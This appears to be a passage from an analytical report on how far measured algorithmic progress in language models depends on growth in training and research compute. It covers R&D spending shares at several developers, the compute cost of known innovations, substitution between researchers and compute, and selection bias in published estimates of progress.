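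The gains from synthetic text may fade in a similar way. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares two ways to stretch a limited supply of text: repeating it and having a model paraphrase it. Paraphrasing worked better for models of up to 600 million parameters with little data. The paper's fitted law predicts that paraphrasing stops helping at 7 billion parameters or more when the data budget is at least four times what the Chinchilla rule recommends. This prediction is also an extrapolation, and it covers only paraphrasing, which adds variety but no new information.

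If filtering and paraphrase do lose value with scale, growth in compute reduces part of measured progress, and the 1.51x annual gain from data would overstate what a frontier laboratory gets from curation. The growing value of a larger collection could more than make up for this, though. Data gains are a counterexample to the claim that the largest gains always need large runs, but they do not make progress independent of compute.

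### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

The benefits of reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers, may depend on the size of the pretrained model, since training can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. Ho thinks learning from human ratings and training in step-by-step reasoning would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. He also cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves, so their advantage depended on how much compute went into reinforcement learning.

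As of August 2026, nobody appears to have published a clean measurement of how the gain from post-training changes with model size. That would require applying the same post-training recipe to pretrained models of several sizes, with known amounts of compute for pretraining and post-training, and developers disclose very little about post-training. One estimate puts the gain from early reasoning models at about 10x on difficult science and mathematics questions, and Anthropic has informally estimated 3x a year for post-training as a whole. Neither estimate shows whether the gain would be larger or smaller in a model ten times the size.

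### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5

People who doubt that progress needs more compute often point to DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Training it took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.8 million chip-hours on more powerful chips and performed about as well or worse. This 11-fold difference is only a rough measure of the gain from better algorithms, because the two models used different chips and data, and some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures. Even a much smaller difference would show that a laboratory can come close to the frontier without matching the largest training run.

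The methods that made this possible still seem to depend on compute. Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most important innovations, including mixture of experts, work best at scale. The run was also small only by frontier standards, since 2.8 million chip-hours is 2,000 chips running day and night for about two months. That figure excludes the experiments that led to the design. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was never money but the ban on shipments of advanced chips, which suggests that it still needed them.

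OpenAI's GPT-5 is a more extreme case. According to Ho, it came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, used about a fifth of the training compute and performed similarly. If the field repeated that fivefold saving every month, it would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Ho presents this figure as obviously absurd and doubts that it reflects real software progress. The two companies used different methods, and the gap between their models reflects those differences more than the speed of progress in the field.

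Comparisons over a longer period are more informative. Ho notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam with about the same training compute, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year. A larger final training run therefore cannot explain the improvement.

Compute can still have contributed through distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one. The usual accounting leaves out the larger model's compute. DistilBERT, released in 2019, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with about 3 per cent of its training compute, but it could not have existed without BERT. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that preceded GPT-5, was partly distilled from the much larger GPT-4.5. If so, o3's training compute understates the compute needed to build it.

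## How compute limits the search for new algorithms

A model's published training compute also leaves out the experiments researchers ran to work out how to build it. According to premise 2, this experiment compute affects how fast developers find new methods, including methods that help small models as much as large ones.

### What experiments are for

Researchers can't yet predict from theory how well a new network component or a new mixture of training text will work, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare them. They also use experiments to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. Developers prepare for a very large run with "derisking runs."

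A small experiment can mislead researchers about a method whose gain grows with compute. Suppose a new method's scaling curve is steeper than the old one's by as much as the transformer's is steeper than the LSTM's, but the two curves cross at 10²⁰ FLOP instead of far below the compute of any useful run. The new method would do worse than the old one in experiments below 10²⁰ FLOP and better in larger runs.

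| Compute of each run (FLOP) | Gain from the new method | Reducible loss compared with the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.22x | 11% higher |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.47x | 5% higher |
| 10²⁰ | 1x | equal |
| 10²² | 4.5x | 10% lower |
| 10²⁴ | 20x | 18% lower |

A group that can use only 10¹⁹ FLOP per run would find that the new method does worse, and would probably drop it. A shortage of compute can therefore change which ideas researchers keep, as well as how many they can test. Small tests can also make a method look better than it is, as they did with the new optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested.

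### Predicting a large run from small ones

Researchers don't have to run every test at full size. In the example, the gain is below 1 in both of the smaller runs, but it doubles from one to the next. A researcher can train both methods at several sizes, fit a line to each method's results, and estimate where the lines cross. A series of runs like this, each several times larger than the last, is called a scaling ladder. Researchers usually drop a method when a larger run does worse than the smaller ones predicted.

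Testing ideas on a ladder of increasing run sizes, and keeping only the best at each step, saves a great deal of compute. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas and plans a final run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It tests all 100 at a thousandth of that size, the best ten at a hundredth and the best two at a tenth. The three rounds use 10, 10 and 20 per cent of the final run's compute, or 40 per cent in all. Testing all 100 ideas at a tenth of full size would use as much compute as ten final runs.

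The differences between slopes are small, which makes them hard to measure. In the example, the ratio of the two losses changes by only about 5 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. If the slopes differed as little as those of the MIT team's two transformers, it would change by less than 1 per cent. Badly chosen hyperparameters can easily cause errors of that size. Trying eight learning rates at every size, as the MIT team did for its narrower models, would remove much of the error but multiply the compute needed for the ladder by eight.

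Rules for transferring hyperparameters from small networks to large ones avoid most of that computation. The best known is maximal update parametrisation, which includes a rule for changing the learning rate as a network gets wider. The optimizer Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the error signal. A unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, so if all n weights move in the direction that reduces the error, the unit's output changes by roughly n·η. Doubling the width therefore doubles the effect of each step, and making η proportional to 1/n keeps the effect constant. If a learning rate of 0.004 works best for a layer 256 units wide, the predicted best rate for one 4,096 units wide is 0.00025. The full method also rescales the initial weights and the output layer.

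The argument covers only width, so researchers need other rules or further tests for depth, batch size and length of training. A transfer rule makes the comparison between two methods fairer, but it can't show which will be better at a size nobody has tried.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) defines a multiplier, x, for how much it helps to predict full-size results from smaller runs. A laboratory with as much compute for research as for its final run can do one full-size experiment. If results from runs a thousand times smaller carry over accurately, it can do a thousand useful experiments, and x is 1,000. Nobody has measured x, and it probably differs between kinds of methods.

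Predictions from small runs can still fail, as the Kaplan rule did when developers extended it to much larger runs. Some problems don't appear in small runs. Testing a method for dividing a model among thousands of chips requires a large cluster, and reinforcement learning may work only on a model that is already capable.

### How developers divide their compute

Most of the compute that AI companies spend on research and development (R&D) seems to go to something other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's R&D spending for 2024 from press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years, so Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and counted the full $2 billion for 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separated training from research, so Epoch AI combined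 the two into $5 billion of R&D.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced over about a year. The largest run was GPT-4.5's, which Epoch thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges put its cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of the R&D bill even at the high end. Epoch's central estimate for all the final runs together is about $500 million.

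*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. No comparable estimate of final runs exists for Anthropic, but its IPO filing shows how it recently divided its compute between R&D and serving customers. Tom's Hardware calculates the shares in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

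| Developer and period | Serving users | R&D | Final runs as a share of R&D spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% | 74%, or $5 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | no estimate |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | not included | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | not included | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% | at least 66%, or $5.9 billion | no estimate |

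The 2025 figures for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's R&D share includes its staff's use of Claude, and free access for users accounts for up to another 7 per cent.

The shares in the last column measure money and probably understate the share of FLOP that went into final runs. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them. If chips did half as much arithmetic per dollar in experiments as in final runs, OpenAI's final runs would account for 17.5 per cent of its R&D FLOP instead of 9.6. The remaining compute goes not only to the search for algorithms but also to generating synthetic training data and to models that a company never releases. Anthropic has recently begun to publish some of its own figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*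 (2026) reports that in one week of July 2026, research led by AI systems used about 12 per cent of the company's AI R&D compute and safety work about 6 per cent. Neither figure separates experiments from final runs.

The size of final training runs is also a poor measure of growth in R&D compute. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, including experiments, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

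Anthropic says in its filing that it runs all its compute as one shared pool and that customers want more than it can supply. Each chip its researchers use could therefore be earning revenue instead, which is good evidence that the company finds experiments valuable. This doesn't show how much progress would slow with fewer experiments.

Companies behind the leaders may need fewer experiments because they can read published papers, study a leader's models or train on their outputs. Denain and Wu predict that such companies will spend a larger share of R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to test it. If the prediction is right, compute limits the discovery of new methods much more than their spread to other companies.

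### What 36 known methods cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how much compute new methods need. It covers 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the models they were based on. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for every model trained in the paper that introduced it, and estimated the speed of its developers' hardware. The last column of the table converts some of his figures into time on eight H100 chips, assuming they run at 30 per cent of peak speed.

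| Innovation | What it does | Compute (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9×10¹⁸ | 1 hour |
| Transformer (2017) | Replaces recurrence with attention | 4×10¹⁹ | 5 hours |
| AdamW (2018) | Adjusts the parameters | 1.8×10¹⁹ | 2 hours |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Rescales numbers inside the network | 1.4×10²⁰ | 16 hours |
| ZeRO (2020) | Splits the parameters and the optimizer's stored values among chips to save memory | negligible | needs about 50 H100s |
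| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention in blocks that suit the chip's memory | 6.2×10²⁰ | 3 days |

Nine of the 36 algorithms took almost no FLOP to develop. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their developers didn't need to train a whole model. Some still needed many chips at once. Developing ZeRO, for example, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

About half of the 36 innovations used no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half used hardware no faster than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The result counts against a strong version of premise 2, because a well-funded university group could have run the published experiments for many of the methods in today's models.

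The compute used to develop new algorithms is rising, however. Among innovations that used a measurable amount of FLOP, the total grew 2.53x a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86x to 3.38x), and hardware speed grew 2.14x a year. Compute per dollar grows only about 1.3x a year, so spending on each innovation roughly doubled every year. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Eight H100s running at 30 per cent of peak speed would need about 13 years to perform that many FLOP.

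Part of this growth may reflect how much compute researchers had rather than how much they needed. Barnett found that researchers with faster hardware used more FLOP. For example, FlashAttention gives the same output as ordinary attention, so its developers could have confirmed that it was correct without training any models.

The experiments have also shrunk relative to the models they are meant to improve. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1x a year, so the compute used to develop a published innovation has fallen, as a share of a large run, by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or 11 in five years. Researchers may have become better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, or companies may do the large tests later and not publish them.

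The catalogue isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because it covers only the paper that introduced each method. It leaves out failed attempts, earlier work that the method built on and later tests at larger scale. This may not matter much for the methods that used the least compute. If the transformer's developers had used ten times the published compute on failed attempts, eight H100s could still run all of that work in just over two days. For methods near the limit, even a few failed attempts could push the total over it.

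The catalogue also omits ideas that nobody tried and ideas that researchers dropped because they did badly in small tests. A method like the one that breaks even at 10²⁰ FLOP would never have appeared if its inventors had stopped at 10¹⁹. So although half the innovations took little compute, a field with little compute might not have recognised their value. Barnett suggests that a shortage of compute could also help the search, because researchers would work more efficiently and look for different methods.

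The catalogue also counts each innovation once, regardless of how much it contributed. The transformer, probably the most valuable, was among those that took the least compute to develop. The large-scale test of the Chinchilla rule took about 6×10²³ FLOP, some 15,000 times as much as the transformer paper. Barnett proposes comparing the compute used to develop each method with its compute-equivalent gain, which would show whether larger discoveries take more compute. The catalogue doesn't cover post-training or methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google have kept secret.

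### Whether researchers can replace compute

A laboratory that is short of chips could try to make up for it by hiring more or better researchers, who would design experiments more carefully and waste fewer of them. How well this works is a question about the elasticity of substitution, which economists write as σ. A standard formula for combining two inputs is the constant-elasticity production function. With K for research compute and L for the number of researchers, it is

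F = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective research effort and γ sets the weight of compute. If σ is above 1, researchers can replace compute, and F grows without limit as a laboratory hires more of them. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. Each extra researcher adds less than the last, and F can't exceed γ^(1/ρ)·K however many people the laboratory hires. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ), and F again has no upper limit.

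Suppose that compute stays fixed, that γ is one-half and that the research effort starts at 1:

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.71 | 2.4x | 3.9x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 10x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 35x | 330x | none |

The value of σ matters little for small changes in staffing but a great deal for a hundredfold increase. No laboratory has increased its staff that much while its compute stayed fixed, so economists have to estimate σ from much smaller changes. Hundredfold increases matter mainly in forecasts where AI systems do the work of researchers.

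### Four laboratories and two estimates

Whitfill and Wu made such an estimate from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, one for each company and year between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants a given research effort as cheaply as possible will buy more of whichever input has become cheaper. For the constant-elasticity function, this gives

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

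where w is the cost of an employee and r is the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with σ = 2.58 will use 380 times as much compute per employee, and a company with σ = 0.5 only three times as much. The slope of the line through the observations is therefore an estimate of σ.

In the compute version of the model, K is simply the amount of research compute. The estimate is 2.58, so researchers can replace compute quite easily. In the frontier-experiments version, the relevant input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest runs:

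E = x · (research compute / training compute)

The estimate is then −0.10. Economic theory rules out a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

The estimates disagree because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as its price fell, as we would expect if compute and researchers can replace each other. But training runs grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as we would expect if hiring more researchers can't replace those experiments.

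The versions also make opposite assumptions about predicting from small runs. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant in the frontier version, so every experiment has to grow as fast as the largest training run. If x instead grew in proportion to the largest run, training compute would cancel out of the formula for E, leaving the compute version. The truth is probably somewhere in between, depending on how much better researchers have become at learning from small experiments.

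The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 implies that R&D spending outside final training runs was about nine times the spending on them. Using the wrong ratio would affect only the constant in the equation if the true ratio stayed the same, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over time.

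The problem is worse for the frontier version, which assumes a fixed ratio and therefore the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. The estimate then depends only on how staff numbers changed with prices and training compute. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which probably explains much of its close fit. The staff numbers include people outside research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources.

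Once Whitfill and Wu allow for guesswork in the data, their two estimates of σ each lie about two and a half standard errors from 1, one above it and the other below. In favour of the frontier version, they point out that adding training compute to the equation should have made no difference if the compute version were correct. They still think it is unclear which version is right.

### The dispute over the ceiling

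Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that compute would limit progress even if AI systems supplied unlimited research labour. They start from the observation that inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy. One study of American manufacturing, for example, put the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at 0.7. The Epoch researchers acknowledge that no good estimate exists for AI research. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which quotes their argument, Tom Davidson calculates that a σ of 0.7 would limit progress to about six times its current speed, however many researchers there were.

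Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide. The studies typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, which reveal little about the ceiling, as the table above shows. Estimates over longer periods tend to find higher values of σ, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around the input that has become plentiful. The studies also count workers without accounting for improvements in their quality. In an informal survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best. If that is right, the speedup from better researchers alone would exceed the 5.7x ceiling, although eight guesses are weak evidence.

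Davidson also argues that the number of experiments matters more than the amount of compute. If a new algorithm needs half the compute to reach a given level, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. One objection is that only experiments near the frontier count, and the largest runs grow too. Davidson replies that over the past ten years the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

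This is his strongest reply, but premise 1 weakens it. If much of the measured gain since 2017 came from running transformers with more compute, the discovery of new methods could have slowed without affecting the measure.

Another argument is that a developer needs only one route to better models, and some routes use little compute. Barnett's nine innovations that used negligible FLOP are examples, though most of them save time or memory without changing the model's abilities at a given training compute. Forethought concludes from these arguments that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would hardly limit progress at first but could do so after researchers' output had grown by several orders of magnitude. The value of σ within this range matters even at the start, since with 1,000 times the researchers, the research effort in the table is three times as large at σ = 1 as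 at 0.83.

Later work from Epoch AI focuses on what the formula leaves out. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that progress may also be limited by how well researchers can divide their work and recombine the results, even if millions of AI systems do the research. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in November 2025 that the debate needs experiments more than further models. A direct test, which nobody appears to have published, would randomly assign different compute budgets to similar teams and compare the methods they found.

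### Evidence from Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of research inside Anthropic based on internal data and staff interviews. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found the company developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3x to 3x and says METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If researchers using AI tools can double the speed of progress, compute can't have been a tight limit.

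However, Anthropic was also buying more compute. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reduces that share to less than half. He assumes that software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling research labour with AI tools makes progress only 1.46 times as fast, and a company has to double its R&D compute too to double the pace. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to double its R&D compute, because more productive researchers make better use of extra chips.

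The spending figures roughly support him. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's compute bill for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Under Tadepalli's formula, a fivefold rise in R&D compute would by itself double the speed of progress. The rise in compute can't be the whole explanation, because the bill includes the cost of running Claude as a research assistant, which counts as labour, and because Anthropic's compute was already growing in the period that METR used for comparison. The formula also assumes that σ is 1, which is disputed, although Tadepalli says his main result doesn't depend on that equation.

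Outsiders can't check which account is right. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company removed the details of what was driving the speed-up from METR's public report because they were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. According to thezvi, the removed parts included the analysis of bottlenecks.

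## How estimates mix compute growth with algorithmic progress

Outsiders rarely see a laboratory's experiments, so they estimate the speed of algorithmic progress from finished models, using each model's training compute, release date and a measure of how good it is. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho describes two ways to turn such data into a yearly rate. The first, which he calls "lines on a graph", is to pick a level of capability, list the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the requirement falls. The second is to fit a formula that relates capability to compute and date, and calculate the rate from its constants. Both methods use data from years when developers were also increasing compute, so the measured rate can include some of the effect of that growth.

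### The standard estimate

Most forecasters use a figure of about 3x a year, which comes from a fitted formula. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and his co-authors collected test results for more than 400 models on three standard text collections, the Penn Treebank and two taken from Wikipedia. About 231 of the models had a known loss, date, parameter count and amount of training text. Most of the results came from some 200 published papers, and the team tested 25 models itself.

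The team took the two terms of the Chinchilla law, for model size N and training text D, and let both also shrink by a fixed percentage each year. With t for the number of years since a reference date, the formula is

L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b·t)

The team left the irreducible loss out of its formula because the data gave poor estimates of it. It tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting the results of models not used in the fit (R² of about 0.91).

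One year of progress multiplies the second term by e^(−b), which has the same effect as training on e^(b/β) times as much text. Text therefore becomes more effective at a rate of b/β a year, and parameters at a/α. Because compute is roughly 6ND, the rate for compute is the sum of the two. The median estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7x gain a year. Pooling the ten best versions of the formula gives a median of 7.8 months.

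The 22,000x total extrapolates that pace from 2014 to 2023. Ho and his co-authors say that no gain of even 10,000x appears directly in their data. Small changes in the pace also change the total a lot over nine years. A halving time of 8.4 months gives about 7,400x, and the two ends of the interval give 190x and 17 million x. Gundlach and colleagues count the 22,000x from 2012 instead of 2014, which lowers the implied yearly rate from 3.0x to 2.5x.

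### Better because later, or better because larger

In this formula, methods improve only with the date, and by the same amount for every laboratory and size of run. To measure that improvement, researchers have to know how much of a newer model's advantage comes from its size, which is difficult when newer models are also larger.

Suppose that every developer trains one model a year, that compute grows 4x a year, and that reducible loss falls 18 per cent a year. All of these explanations fit the data equally well:

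| Scaling exponent | Yearly fall in loss from larger runs | Yearly fall in loss from better methods | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.144 | 18% | none | none |
| 0.10 | 13% | 6% | 1.8x a year |
| 0.05 | 7% | 12% | 14x a year |

Only models of different sizes from the same year can show which exponent is right. The real data include some, because some groups train small models every year, but compute and year are still strongly correlated. Ho and his co-authors list this as a limitation, saying it makes the contributions of compute growth and algorithmic progress hard to separate.

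A spread of sizes doesn't solve the problem if a new method changes the slope. Suppose researchers have only four results from the fitted curves for the LSTM and the early-style transformer. Two are LSTMs trained in 2013 with 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and two are transformers trained in 2023 with 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP. A formula with a single exponent and a steady yearly improvement gives a gain of 67x over the decade. If the transformers had used 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP instead, the same formula would give 128x. The methods are the same, so the whole difference comes from the larger runs. Neither figure is the transformer's gain at a chosen scale, which the curves put at 29x for 10¹⁷ FLOP and about 600x for 10²¹.

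Ho and his co-authors tested for the effect of the transformer by adding a term that lowers its loss by a fixed percentage. The best fit was 4.6 per cent, equivalent to 7.2x as much compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. Because the percentage is fixed, the test could not have detected a steeper curve, where the percentage grows with scale. The 60x that Gundlach and colleagues compare with their own result is an older figure for translation, which Ho's paper quotes from Hernandez and Brown.

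The team also allowed the rate of progress to change once, and found a pronounced break only at the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. A single large change of method would produce such a break, although the team cautions that it has too little data for a firm conclusion. When the team excluded transformers, it estimated that the compute requirement halved every 8.8 months, but the estimate's uncertainty interval was so wide that it included no progress at all.

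### When developers choose the size of a run

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to the assumption that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any one time. Taken literally, this means that in 2025 Anthropic could not have had better algorithms than xAI, or xAI better ones than universities. He therefore adds a term, ε, for how much better or worse a model's algorithms are than the average for its date. Developers learn something about ε from small experiments before choosing the size of a training run, so that size may depend on ε.

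To show the consequences, he keeps only the part of the formula that concerns training text, and takes logarithms:

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − b·t − β·ε

Researchers can't observe ε, so they fit the equation without the last term. If, among models of the same date, those trained on more text also have better methods, loss falls with D partly because of the methods, and the fitted β is too high. The fit then attributes too much of the improvement over the years to growth in D, so the fitted b is too low. Both errors lower the estimated rate of progress, b/β. If the models trained on more text have worse methods, both errors go the other way and the estimated rate is too high.

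Whitfill's result simplifies to a short formula. Let r be the true rate of algorithmic progress and g the growth rate of D, both as logarithms per year. Let k be the amount by which ε rises, on average, with each unit of ln D among models of the same date. Then

estimated r + g = (true r + g) / (1 + k)

By the same reasoning, faster compute growth makes the error larger, even if developers' choices are no more biased. Suppose that algorithms improve 2x a year and compute grows 4x. If k is 0.25, which means that a run ten times larger than others of its date has methods about 1.8 times as efficient, the estimate of algorithmic progress is 1.3x a year. If k is −0.25, the estimate is 4x. With no growth in compute, the estimates would be 1.7x and 2.5x.

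Whitfill checked the argument by simulation, using the real dates and amounts of training text from Ho's data. He set the true rate at 0.45 a year, or about 1.6x, and created 1,000 artificial data sets for each level of correlation between ε and ln D. The estimated rate was 0.165, or 1.2x a year, with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.93, or 2.5x a year, with a correlation of −0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

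He doesn't claim to know the sign of the correlation. Companies with the most data may also have the best engineers, which would make it positive. But a company that only wants to release the leading model has no reason to train a very large one if its methods already put it ahead, which would make it negative. Scale-dependent methods also suggest a positive correlation, because they reward large runs. If that effect dominates, the standard estimate is too low.

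Whitfill's evidence on the size of the bias points the other way. Experiments that vary the amount of text while keeping the method fixed give a β of around 0.37, but Ho and his co-authors estimated around 0.04. Dividing b by the larger value would make estimated progress nine times slower, with the compute requirement halving only about every six years. In his essay, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

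The factor of nine is much less secure than the argument about bias, and Whitfill describes it as a first pass. The two values of β come from different formulas. The experimental value describes only the reducible loss, while Ho's preferred formula has no irreducible part, so its β describes the whole loss, which falls by a much smaller percentage. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, when 1.3×10²² FLOP is divided optimally between model size and training text, 1 per cent more text reduces the total loss by only about 0.03 per cent, close to Ho's value. Leaving out the irreducible loss also makes b smaller, and Ho and colleagues report that including it hardly changed the rate of progress. The bias still affects almost any estimate from published models. To avoid it, Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or data from events that changed developers' compute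 without changing their methods.

### Easy and hard targets

The alternative is to compare how much compute models need to reach a fixed level of performance. This avoids the need for a formula, but the result depends on the level chosen. Hernandez and Brown's 44x gain, measured this way, implies that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu, whose work Epoch AI summarises, studied about a hundred image-recognition models and report that the rate from this method can vary about tenfold between an easy and a hard target. Their own estimate, from a formula fitted to all the models, is that efficiency doubled every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

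The estimates vary partly because the gain from an algorithm depends on scale. In the MIT team's curves, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM is 7.9x at an easier target and 29x at a harder one. Spread over the five years from 2012 to 2017, those gains come to 1.5x and 2.0x a year for the same pair of methods.

Growth in compute affects estimates of algorithmic progress through the choice of target. Researchers usually pick a performance level that matters at the time, and larger training runs keep raising it. A study in 2026 will therefore tend to use a harder target than one in 2020, and may find faster progress even if methods are improving no faster.

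### Holding compute fixed

Forethought uses figures from the first version of the MIT paper, published before Gundlach and colleagues lowered their estimates, to show how much progress would remain if training runs had stayed the same size. As compute grew from 2017 to 2025, the total efficiency gain over the LSTM reached 21,400x, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the total gain was 155x, doubling about every 13 months.

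The last two rows of the table repeat the comparison with the revised exponents and the first version's 2025 budget of 2×10²³ FLOP. They also include the 2.6x from scale-invariant improvements.

| Curves and compute | Total gain by 2025 | Doubling time, counted from 2017 | Doubling time, counted from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, compute growing | 21,400x | 7 months | 11 months |
| First version, 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout | 155x | 13 months | 21 months |
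| Revised, compute growing | about 8,800x | 7 months | 12 months |
| Revised, 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout | about 160x | 13 months | 21 months |

The revision more than halves the total at the frontier but barely changes the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP. In both versions, holding compute fixed slows measured progress to a little over half its rate. The choice of starting year affects the measured rate nearly as much. Gundlach and colleagues calculate yearly rates as if the LSTM were the method of 2012, which makes every doubling time longer than in Forethought's comparison.

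Estimates also depend on the level at which compute is held fixed, as Forethought points out. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the revised curves give a doubling time of about 10 months from 2017. The first version of the paper says in its text that progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP was only 20x, which can't be right because the team had already measured a 26x gap between the LSTM and the transformer at about 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. The revision gives the 20x for 10¹⁶ FLOP instead.

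Even the slower rate comes mostly from replacing the LSTM, which Forethought notes accounts for almost all of the 155x gain. Without that step, the gain is only 2.6x, and efficiency takes almost six years to double. The MIT team did not test better training data, so this figure leaves it out. The experiment with yearly recipes and data sets included better data and used only transformers. In small runs, it found a gain of 1.57x a year, which means efficiency doubles about every 18 months. This is the cleanest measurement of progress without compute growth, and it is well below 3x a year.

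Larger models give higher but rougher estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared models with similar training budgets and measured how much more capable the later ones were. The increases ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 a year on the paper's own capability scale, with a median of 0.4. That range is too wide to show much more than that capability rose. The comparison between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, which used about the same training compute, gave 2x to 5x a year. Those models used about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest small runs, so methods whose benefits depend on scale could explain part of why the estimate is higher. Post-training could too, because it improves gpt-oss-20b's score and the small runs had none.

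### Current estimates

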